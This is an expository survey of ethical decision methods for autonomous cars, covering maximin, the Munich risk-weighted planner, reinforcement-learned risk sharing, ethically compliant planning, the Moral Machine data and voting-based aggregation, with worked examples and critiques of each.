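Leben (2019) defends maximin on other grounds in a later book, *Ethics for Robots*. He treats morality as an adaptation to the problem of getting self-interested organisms to cooperate, and argues that maximin solves this problem best. The argument has some force, because people who do badly under a scheme have the most reason to abandon it. But pedestrians also have to cooperate with autonomous cars, and they might not accept a rule that sacrifices four of them because one passenger's odds are slightly worse.

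### Maximin over many decisions

Even if each car protects the worst-off person in front of it, the worst-off person overall may do badly. Rawls's *difference principle* requires any inequality to improve the situation of the least advantaged. *Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post that counts Leben among the defenders of Rawlsian algorithms, argues that systems can each satisfy this principle on their own without satisfying it together.

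Maximin can concentrate risk on one person when each car applies it separately. For example, if a trader has a stall on a narrow corner, each passing car might have to choose between a path that gives its own passenger a 0.0006 chance of death and one that gives the trader a 0.0005 chance. A car using maximin always takes the second path. After 1,000 cars, the trader has had a 39% chance of being killed, while no passenger has been in any danger. If every car had taken the first path, nobody would have faced a risk above 0.0006. To prevent risk from building up in this way, a car would need to know what risks other cars had already imposed on the same person.

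Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri tested maximin over a long series of decisions in simulated berry harvesting. Their agents learn by trial and error when to gather berries, eat them or give them to others, and receive a bonus when an action improves the position of the group's worst-off member. Groups with the bonus developed fairer sharing habits, and their worst-off members did better than those in groups without it. The simulation is a poor guide to collisions, because its agents can remedy a shortage by handing over a berry, while injuries from a crash often can't be undone.

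### A planner with four risk principles

Geisslinger and colleagues use maximin as one principle among several, because they think no single principle distributes risk acceptably. Their planner repeats four steps as the car moves:

1. It samples many trajectories and calculates the risk that each one poses to each road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
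3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best level that has any.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the car follows it for one time step.

The planner compares valid trajectories on risk, comfort and mobility, meaning how quickly the car gets to its destination. If there are no valid trajectories, it compares the remaining ones on risk alone.

The risk part of the cost combines four terms. Geisslinger and colleagues define it for each trajectory as follows, with two of the terms grouped together:

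$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B\,(J_B - J_R) + w_M J_M + w_E J_E$$

One version of their preprint prints *J*<sub>B</sub> where *J*<sub>R</sub> should be. Read literally, this misprint would cancel *J*<sub>B</sub> altogether. With the notation slightly simplified, the four terms are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R_i \qquad\quad J_E = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad\quad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

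Here *n* is the number of road users, *R*ᵢ is the risk to person *i*, *H*ᵢ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and *r*ᵢ is that person's responsibility for the danger. The weights *w* determine how much each principle counts.

*J*<sub>B</sub>, the Bayes term, is the average risk, so it favours the trajectory with the lowest total risk. *J*<sub>E</sub>, the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two people. *J*<sub>M</sub>, the maximin term, is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is. Geisslinger and colleagues include it because a probable bruise and an improbable death can have the same risk. The exponent *γ* is at least 1 and reduces the term, since harm is never more than 1. *J*<sub>R</sub> subtracts part of the risk to people who created the danger.

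With weights of 1, an exponent of 1 and no responsibility term, the worked case comes out as follows.

| Manoeuvre | Bayes | Equality | Maximin | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mount the pavement | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Steer into the barrier | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The car steers into the barrier. The pavement has the lowest average risk and the smallest inequality, but its maximin term alone is twice the barrier's total. If the chance of hitting the pedestrian fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the pavement's total would fall only to 0.901, and it would still be the worst of the three options. If the chance were exactly zero, the harm would disappear and the total would fall to zero. A bell curve never reaches zero, so the software needs a cut-off below which it ignores a possible collision, and the choice of cut-off can determine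 where the car steers.

Unlike the maximin term, Leben's procedure picks the pavement, although both are presented as derived from Rawls. They differ because Leben takes the worst-off person to be the one with the worst chances, while Geisslinger and colleagues take it to be the one who would be worst hurt in a collision. Asking for a "Rawlsian" car therefore doesn't specify what it should do.

The result also depends on the weights. If the weight of the maximin term were below about 0.17, with the others still at 1, the pavement would have the lowest cost. An exponent of 21 would have the same effect.

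### How the terms interact

The equality term can lead the planner to prefer a trajectory because that trajectory endangers more people. Suppose the only people present are a cyclist, who faces a risk of 0.30, and a passenger, who faces none. With equal weights, the Bayes and equality terms add up to 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. If another trajectory left the cyclist's risk unchanged and raised the passenger's to 0.30, the sum would be 0.30 + 0 = 0.30. Other things being equal, the planner would prefer the second trajectory, although it helps nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, designers can avoid the problem by giving the equality term no more than half the weight of the Bayes term.

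Bystanders can also change the car's choice without being in any danger. The Bayes and equality terms shrink as more people enter the scene, while the maximin term does not. If the maximin term has a weight of 0.1 and the others have a weight of 1, the pavement has the lowest cost in the worked case, at 0.18 against 0.225 for the barrier. If the sensors then detect 27 more people who are in no danger, the cost falls to 0.099 for the pavement and 0.045 for the barrier, so the car steers into the barrier. Geisslinger and colleagues average the risks so that the weights will mean the same thing in a crowded street as in an empty one, but here the averaging makes the effect of the weights depend on how many people are present.

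The responsibility term has a similar difficulty. Geisslinger and colleagues want it to discourage reckless behaviour, such as stepping in front of an autonomous car in the knowledge that it will stop. They give it the same weight as the Bayes term so that the planner will never try to increase a responsible person's risk without some benefit. The printed formulas do not guarantee this, because *J*<sub>B</sub> divides the risks by the number of people and *J*<sub>R</sub> does not. Together, the two terms multiply a person's risk by

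$$w_B\left(\frac{1}{n} - r_i\right)$$

If there are three people and one has a responsibility of 0.5, this factor is negative for that person, so these terms would reward the car for putting them in more danger. Dividing *J*<sub>R</sub> by *n* as well would fix this, because (1 − *r*ᵢ)/*n* is always positive.

Kirchmair and Paulo have also criticised the combination on more general grounds. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) cites their published comment, which says that the planner takes some of the principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Opposition alone is not a fault, since the weights exist to settle conflicts. It becomes one when a term pulls the car towards something that none of the principles' defenders would want, as with levelling down.

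### The maximum acceptable risk

The planner's fifth principle is a risk threshold, *R*<sub>max</sub>. The planner treats any trajectory above this threshold as invalid and may use one only when nothing better is available. Geisslinger and colleagues give the example of a car behind a cyclist. Overtaking would exceed the threshold, so the car stays behind, however much time passing would save. The threshold works as a constraint in ordinary driving but can be exceeded in an emergency, much like the soft constraints of Gerdes and Thornton.

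The car's own occupants may face several possible collisions on one trajectory. The planner treats these as independent and combines them:

$$R = 1 - \prod_i (1 - R_i)$$

Separate risks of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, combine to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The planner combines risks this way only for its own car, because it has less information about the dangers other people face.

A stricter threshold does not always lead to a more cautious choice. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to each person's risk in the worked case, assuming that the planner does not already class any manoeuvre as a collision. Comfort and mobility are left out.

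| *R*<sub>max</sub> | Valid manoeuvres | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Pavement and barrier | Barrier |
| 0.10 | Pavement | Pavement |
| 0.05 | None, so the planner compares all three | Barrier |

Tightening the limit from 0.25 to 0.10 sends the car onto the pavement, because a trajectory that meets the limit is preferred to any that does not, however they compare on other criteria. Tightening it further removes that advantage, because the pavement trajectory then fails to meet the limit too.

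Every planner relies on some judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Governments already make such judgments when they set speed limits and safe distances, which trade safety against traffic flow. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication of where the threshold for acceptable risk might lie, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine. They leave both the threshold and the weights to public agreement.

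### Who gained in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic scenarios. The "ethical" planner used equal weights, the "selfish" planner minimised the risk to its own car, and the "standard" planner ignored risk. The 2,000 scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were hand-designed dangerous situations.

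Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison focuses on the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, and exposed other road users to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists benefited most, and the drop in their risk was larger than the small increase in the car's. They still faced higher risks than people in vehicles because the same collision injures them more.

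The injuries in the simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern. For pedestrians and cyclists, however, the ethical and selfish planners produced similar total harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this exception to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The benefit to these road users is therefore clearer in the planner's predictions than in the simulated outcomes.

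The experiment left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. It also lacked the most useful comparison, a purely utilitarian planner that only minimises total risk. Such a planner also protects people outside the car, so without it the results do not show whether the equality and maximin terms contributed anything.

As of February 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) had tested the software only in simulation. That month, TUM (2023) announced plans to try it on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

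### Ranking people's claims

In the Munich planner, a risk of 0.2 counts the same for a passenger as for a pedestrian, unless one of them is more responsible for the danger. *Ethical valence theory* allows the car to treat them differently. In this theory, every road user has a moral claim on the car not to be harmed, but some claims are stronger than others. Designers assign each person a *valence*, the strength of their claim, based on features that society considers relevant, such as being on foot. The car also has a moral profile, which determines how far it favours its own passengers. The theory provides a framework for comparing different valences and profiles and judging whether people would accept them, but not for determining which are correct.

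Suppose the pedestrian ranks first in the worked case, the cyclist second and the passenger third, and the profile protects people outside the car unless the passenger's harm would exceed 0.5. The car steers into the barrier, because the passenger's harm there is only 0.25. If that harm were 0.7, the car would brake instead to protect the pedestrian. If the passenger ranked first and the cyclist second, the car would mount the pavement.

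A ranking makes it easy to see whom the car favours, whereas maximin can switch from protecting a passenger to protecting a pedestrian because an estimate changed by a few hundredths. But a ranking requires someone to rank people in advance. Ranking by type of road user has some justification, since drivers bring most of the danger into traffic. The same software could also rank people by age or social status, but this would conflict with the equal treatment that ethics committees demand.

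### Teaching a car to share risk

A car can also learn to distribute risk by trial and error. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained software called EthicAR with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The rewards were for ordinary driving: making progress, keeping to a suitable speed, driving smoothly and avoiding crashes. Li and Okhrin kept risk separate, as a cost with an upper limit. They took the Bayes, equality and maximin terms from the Munich planner and left out responsibility. The training solves

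$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\, J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\, \big]$$

Here *π* is the car's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, *J* is the expected reward, *D* is the expected risk over time, and *η* is the limit on *D*. While *D* exceeds the limit, the multiplier *λ* rises and the car loses more reward for each unit of risk. When *D* falls below the limit, *λ* falls. The limit applies to an average over whole journeys, so a policy could satisfy it and still occasionally take a large risk.

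Dangerous moments are rare in normal traffic, so a program has few examples to learn from. EthicAR stores its experiences and returns most often to those it predicted badly, shifting the weight between errors about reward and errors about risk. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 scenarios that the self-driving company Waymo recorded in six American cities, then tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risks with the strictest limit, 0.6. The "selfish" version counted only the risk to the car, and the "standard" program had no risk cost.

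| Version | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish version cut the risk to others by three quarters, since a car that avoids being hit also avoids hitting people. Counting everyone's risk reduced that risk further and also made the car itself safer. Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving benefits the car as well as others. With the loosest limit, though, the selfish version was safer for the car, at 0.025 against 0.031.

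In one everyday driving scenario, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The standard program and simpler versions of the ethical one squeezed past with very little room, but EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist.

Li and Okhrin also trained simpler versions of the program without the special replay, without the network's memory of earlier moments, or with the risk cost mixed into the reward. In five of the seven comparisons among these, the "ethical" version put other people at more risk than the selfish one. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between scenarios. Still, an ethical cost that considers everyone does not make a car protect others if the training fails to teach it. A planner that calculates the cost directly for each trajectory does not have this problem.

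### Risk from other people's point of view

All these methods use the information available to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that a manoeuvre can be safe by the car's calculations and still look dangerous to the person beside it. Suppose a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The other driver lacks the software's exact information about what the car is about to do.

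Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore calculate each risk twice, once using the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once using the other road user's uncertainty about the car. They say that the Munich planner ignores such asymmetries. That criticism is only partly fair, because the planner's harm formula already gives the lighter party in a collision a greater change of speed. The main difference from the new method is that the planner uses a single probability of collision for both parties.

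The new planner balances risk against keeping to its route and speed. It can minimise the car's own risk ("egoistic"), the risk from other people's points of view ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective"). The researchers tested it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recordings of an American motorway. They ran each scenario seven times: three each for the altruistic and collective versions, with other road users' uncertainty about the car set to low, moderate and high, and once for the egoistic version, which does not use that uncertainty.

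Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one increased the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version, which ignores the car's own passengers, had the highest overall risk. It put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did. It is therefore a poor choice even for someone who cares only about total risk.

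The car also adapted to how well other drivers could predict its actions. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they had a good idea of what it would do. When they were less certain, it slowed down and joined behind them, where there was more room. Considering others slowed the car only slightly. At the T-junctions, it covered an average of 52.3 metres in the egoistic version and between 51.7 and 52.0 metres in the collective one.

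These percentages depend on how uncertain other drivers are about what the autonomous car will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand rather than measuring it, because models of what drivers expect from such a car are at an early stage. The other vehicles in the simulation also kept to their paths whatever the car did, so it could not include accidents caused by drivers reacting to the car. A driver startled by a car cutting in may brake or swerve and cause a real accident, which would be a strong reason to take that driver's view into account.

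A car can frighten another driver without causing an accident. A considerate human driver avoids doing this, and an autonomous car probably should too. But if fear counts as risk, a nervous person has a stronger claim to the car's protection than a calm person in the same danger, and the car may shift real risk onto the calm person to reassure the nervous one. A designer can prevent this by treating fear and risk separately, so that the car reduces other people's fear only when doing so does not put anyone in greater danger.

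## Virtue by example and judgements learned from people

A considerate driver who sees a nervous cyclist leaves more room without doing a calculation. Virtue ethics takes such a person as its standard, so an action is right if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in a similar situation. This standard gives software little to compute, because nobody can judge a driver's character from a single manoeuvre. It also assumes that somebody already knows what the virtuous person would do.

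Some programmers therefore replace character with examples of good conduct, which a car can copy without having any virtues.

### Ethically compliant planning

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, built a planner that can follow examples, forbidden states or weighted duties. It uses a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of choices made one after another. The model lists the possible states, the available actions, a reward for each step, and the probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A *policy* π assigns an action to every state. Its value *V*<sup>π</sup> is the total reward the car can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The moral principle *ρ* is a separate test, which a whole policy either passes or fails:

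$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

A simpler approach is to put morality into the rewards, for instance by subtracting points for speeding near a school. Svegliato and colleagues object that small changes to rewards can cause large changes in behaviour, and that developers using a single reward must convert moral wrongs into minutes of driving time. They test whole policies because a car that checked only its next action might turn onto a road where every later action broke the principle.

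Each of their three principles is a deliberately simplified version of a moral theory.

| Principle | Theory behind it | A policy passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | Divine command theory, on which a deity's commands determine right and wrong | It has no chance of entering a forbidden state |
| Weighted duties | W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, which can conflict | The expected penalty for neglected duties stays within a tolerance |
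| Examples | Virtue ethics | Each of its actions matches one in an exemplary journey |

In symbols, the conditions are

$$T(s, \pi(s), f) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s \in S,\ f \in F$$

$$\sum_{s \in S} d(s)\,J^\pi(s) \le \tau$$

$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there are } m \in M \text{ and } i \text{ with } s = m(s_i) \text{ and } \pi(s) = m(a_i)$$

*S* is the set of all states and *F* the set of forbidden ones. *J*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) is the car's expected total penalty when it starts in state *s*, *d*(*s*) is the probability of starting there, and *τ* is the tolerance. *M* is the set of exemplary journeys, and *m*(*s*ᵢ) and *m*(*a*ᵢ) are the *i*-th state and action of journey *m*. A standard linear-programming solver can handle all three conditions. Utilitarian and Kantian principles may need harder, nonlinear methods, and Svegliato and colleagues leave them for later work.

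In the simulated city, a car drives along streets, county roads and highways with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph respectively. Each road has light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. The car can drive 10 mph below the limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. Rewards reflect driving time, so a car without a moral principle takes the shortest route at high speed.

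The *price of morality* is the largest loss of value, over all starting states, from choosing the best policy that passes instead of the best policy overall:

$$\psi = \lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho} - V^{\pi^*} \rVert_\infty$$

The table gives this price on three journeys as a percentage of the value of the unrestricted policy.

| Principle | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
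| Forbidden states | High speed | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Forbidden states | High speed, or normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Weighted duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Weighted duties | Tolerance 6 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 21.4 |
| Weighted duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Examples | Cautious driving | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Examples | Cautious driving that also avoids highways and busy places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

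Cautious examples slow the car exactly as much as the longer list of forbidden states does. With either, the fastest permitted way to drive is at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The virtue-ethics version is therefore a list of allowed actions that produces the same driving as a list of forbidden ones, and it does not represent consideration or courage.

The last row conflicts with the formula, under which an action passes if any example contains it. Adding examples should only give the car more choice, so the price should not rise. It rose because the experiment evidently required the car to be cautious and also to avoid highways and places such as the school, which may be sensible but adds a restriction rather than an example.

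The duties also behave oddly. The car has a duty to drive smoothly and another to drive carefully. It neglects the first if it goes slowly in light pedestrian traffic. With a tolerance of 9, it sometimes broke the speed limit on the first road and drove at the limit there even among many pedestrians, then drove carefully for the rest of the journey. Ross holds that a duty gives way only to a weightier duty, but here one gives way to a quicker journey because the planner treats the tolerance as an allowance to use up.

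In the worked case, forbidding any state in which someone is injured rules out all three manoeuvres, since each carries some risk of injury. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider the model. If the car's only duty is not to injure people and the penalty equals the harm, each manoeuvre's expected penalty is its risk. A tolerance of 0.25 then rules out only braking, and the car takes whichever of the other two gets it to its destination sooner, presumably the pavement. The examples permit nothing unless an exemplary driver has been in exactly this state, and such a driver would probably have stayed further back from the cyclist and never reached it.

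Separating the task from the ethical principle helped developers. Seven planning and robotics experts with no background in ethics each programmed the same requirements twice, once by changing the rewards and once by defining duties. The car could drive fast in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per journey on average, and it could never drive fast in heavy traffic. Every policy built from duties met the requirements and was as quick as they allowed, while most of those built from rewards were too aggressive or needlessly slow. Defining duties took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for changing the rewards. The study is small, but the difference in errors is large. A follow-up by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, extends the method to settings that need a *moral community*, the group whose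 interests count.

### Confucian examples for a language model

The main practical weakness of driving by example is that it relies on exact matches, and no two traffic scenes are identical. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, search for similar scenes instead. They had a language model extract keywords from 131 Confucian and related classics, then reduced a list of 40 to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety, moderation and courage. They attached these to 135 simulated highway scenes, each with a chain of reasoning and an action. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, corrected the results. While driving, the language model receives the three stored cases most similar to its current situation.

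The software measures closeness from the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Two vehicles in the same position score 1, and the score falls to 0.78 if one is 5 metres further ahead and to 0.10 if it is a lane's width to the side. Current positions make up 70% of the total, and predicted positions a second later make up 30%. This is a clever way to find scenes with similar physics, but virtue ethics requires situations to be similar in ways that matter morally, and the measure does not distinguish an ambulance from a delivery van in the same place.

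Bi and colleagues ran each version 200 times at each of three traffic densities. The table shows the percentage of runs with no collision in 30 steps.

| Guidance | Light traffic | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian cases | 93.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Same scenes without the principles | 85.5 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Cases based on traffic-safety rules | 88.0 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
| Instructions to drive conservatively | 93.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
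| No cases | 84.0 | 70.0 | 57.0 |

The Confucian version drove more slowly than the one without principles, which may explain some of its safety but cannot explain all of it, since the conservative version was much slower still and crashed more in medium and dense traffic. But the five-point gain over the same scenes without principles in dense traffic could easily be chance. The safety-rule cases are also a weak comparison, because they did worse in dense traffic than no cases at all. Even a clear gain would show that the principles help a language model avoid collisions, which is useful but doesn't show that the model drives virtuously.

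### The Moral Machine

Whoever selects the examples decides whose conduct counts as exemplary. Other researchers have tried to avoid this by asking as many people as possible. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe an online game they launched in June 2016. Players see a car with failed brakes and choose which of two outcomes they prefer, each of which kills one to five characters. The 20 characters include a girl, a doctor, a criminal and a dog.

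The game varies nine factors: the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers, and whether the car has to swerve. A session contains 13 dilemmas, most of them drawn from a pool of about 26 million. Over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

Awad and colleagues calculated how much each factor changed the probability that players would spare a character, averaged over the other features of the dilemma. Age changed it by 0.49, meaning that players spared the younger group in about three choices out of four. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also tended to spare women, fit people, people of high status and people crossing legally. They had weak preferences for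 sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its players had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. Its players had stronger preferences for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

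Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Differences between demographic groups were smaller. Among the 492,921 players who gave personal details, age, education, sex, income, politics and religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

Despite its size, this dataset offers almost no guidance on the worked case. Each manoeuvre endangers one adult who has done nothing illegal, so none of the strong preferences applies. According to Awad and colleagues, the remaining preferences are probably too weak to matter for policy. The game also treats every death as certain, so it doesn't show how people would weigh a 0.1 chance of a severe injury against a 0.8 chance of a mild one.

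### A vote for every dilemma

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the game's data into a decision procedure. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. The system learns a model of each person's preferences over all possible outcomes.
3. It combines these into a single model of the public's preferences.
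4. When a car faces a dilemma, the system predicts how the public would rank the options and applies a voting rule.

In the model, each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*ₓ, which is a weighted sum of features such as the number of victims and their ages. Individual opinions scatter around this average in a bell curve. The predicted share of people who prefer outcome *a* to outcome *b* is then

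$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi(\mu_a - \mu_b)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *a*'s average is higher by 1, the model predicts that 84% of people prefer it.

Plurality voting, which counts first choices, and the Borda count, which awards points for every place in a ranking, often pick different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under their model. The option with the highest *μ* at least ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. With the Borda count, removing a losing option also leaves the winner unchanged, which is valuable in a car because its list of possible manoeuvres changes constantly.

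These results come from the assumption that opinions scatter around a single average. Real opinion can split into camps, as in an example from Noothigattu and colleagues. Half of the voters rank five options in the order *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*, and the other half rank them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. Under the Borda count, *x* beats *y* by 6 points to 5, but if *u* and *v* drop out, *y* beats *x* by 3 to 2. The model excludes such splits, so the "vote" amounts to finding the option with the highest learned score, which resembles a utilitarian calculation with weights taken from an online game.

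*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) shows that comparing options by majority preference selects the same winner. It leaves open whether voters could manipulate the system by misreporting their views, which would be a concern if people knew cars would act on the results.

### From what people prefer to what is right

The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about what *is* the case do not by themselves establish what *ought* to be. Moral Machine players spared executives more often than homeless people, but this does not make it permissible for a car to do so. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving decided in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by any personal feature, including age. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues,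 2024) uses the game's data as a benchmark, but describes it as a record of human responses, not a prescription for how a system should act. Bi and colleagues cite a 2019 letter to *Nature* in which Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin rejected the Moral Machine experiment as a basis for policymaking.

One defence, which Noothigattu and colleagues quote from a paper by Conitzer and colleagues, is that individual moral mistakes cancel out when a system combines many people's views. This works for mistakes that point in different directions, but averaging does not remove a prejudice that most people share, and a larger sample only measures it more precisely. There are signs of this in the data. Players from countries with greater economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally, so a car trained on their answers would do the same.

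Noothigattu and colleagues also restrict voting to cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has not settled the matter. A country could therefore ban decisions based on status, or a designer could remove status from the list of features. This is a good safeguard, but somebody has to decide on moral grounds to exclude status and keep the number of victims. The votes cannot settle that, since players had preferences about both.

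Awad and colleagues make a more modest case for their data, which they say policymakers should not treat as the final word because the players chose to take part and may not represent their countries. But they argue that even a solution all ethicists accepted would be useless if the public rejected it and kept driving ordinary cars. A government that gives children no priority should expect an outcry when a car kills a child, and should have its explanation ready. On this view, the majority need not be right for its opinion to help determine which policies can succeed or to alert ethicists to something they have overlooked.

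### Choices at the wheel

People may also act differently from how they answer. Many who approve of harm-minimising cars would not buy one, and choosing an outcome in an illustrated survey is very different from steering a car. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put 189 people in a virtual-reality car that was about to hit somebody whichever of two lanes it took. Only seven drivers hit the larger group when one person stood in one lane and two or six in the other, and twelve did when one person stood against four. Drivers also spared children over adults and adults over the elderly.

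On these points, behaviour in the simulator agreed with the survey answers, which gives some support for using surveys. But the drivers faced no real danger. When the alternative to hitting people was to drive off a cliff, their choices fitted a simple rule of sacrificing themselves to save five or more people, and about half did so even for the smallest groups. It is hard to believe that half of all drivers would do this on a real mountain road. Some participants also said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, so they may not have understood the choice as the researchers intended.

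In an experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues, most drivers mounted the pavement and hit the one person there to spare a larger group on the road. The researchers had expected drivers to protect people on the pavement, since German law penalises driving there and pedestrians go there to be safe. A car that learned from these drivers would treat the pavement almost like another lane. The result could be a discovery about morality or a reason to distrust the drivers, depending on how much a pedestrian's claim to a safe place should count, which the experiment cannot determine.

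### The Ethical Decision Head

Chatbot developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) applies this method to car crashes. Its software takes over when braking can't prevent a collision, and either keeps the car on course or swerves it left or right.

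The comparisons came from two people at a college who had never studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. They looked at pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to give each trajectory *τ* a score *R*(*τ*) that predicts these choices:

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_A) - R(\tau_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

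Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly between two trajectories, and a lead of 2 predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. The driving policy learned by trial and error to earn a reward that was 70% learned score and 30% fixed safety terms.

Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 crash scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each is a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The format matches that of the CARLA driving simulator, but the researchers did not run the scenarios in it. They took the right answers from a rulebook, in which the "utilitarian" answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians and the "Kantian" answer is always to stay on course. This is the same doubtful reading of Kant that Pickering and Burnham used. The policy learned the Kantian answer reliably, but Mbrice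 and colleagues treat this only as a check on their setup, since a program that ignored the scenario would do equally well.

The policy trained with human feedback matched the utilitarian answer 42.5% of the time, compared with a peak of 90.3% without the feedback. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the car faithfully learned "human ethics as humans practice it".

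The results do not support so large a conclusion. Two raters are too few to represent people in general, as the researchers acknowledge. The policy trained on their feedback also never swerved left, although that was the right answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. A fault in training would explain why the car swerved right but never left, whereas a taste for heroism or inaction would not, and a caption in the paper describes the reward model as overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences. The self-sacrifice is also puzzling because the rulebook counts only pedestrians, so a car that endangered its passengers to spare pedestrians should usually have scored well.

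The two accuracy figures may not be comparable. A score of 42.5% is 17 out of 40 test scenarios, but no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3%, so that figure probably comes from the training curve. The experiment shows that a car trained on human feedback can depart a long way from a stated principle, but not whether the raters' moral views or the training caused this.

### Whether a learned score can show its reasons

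A reward model outputs one number, and an investigator can't tell from it whether a car swerved to save more people or because of a quirk in the training data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, show that a model of moral choices can be interpretable. They trained a neural network on about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They then built a simple model that adds up a weight for each character, and kept adding readable rules until it predicted the decisions almost as well as the network.

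| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| Each kind of character has its own weight | 73.2% |
| Adds penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
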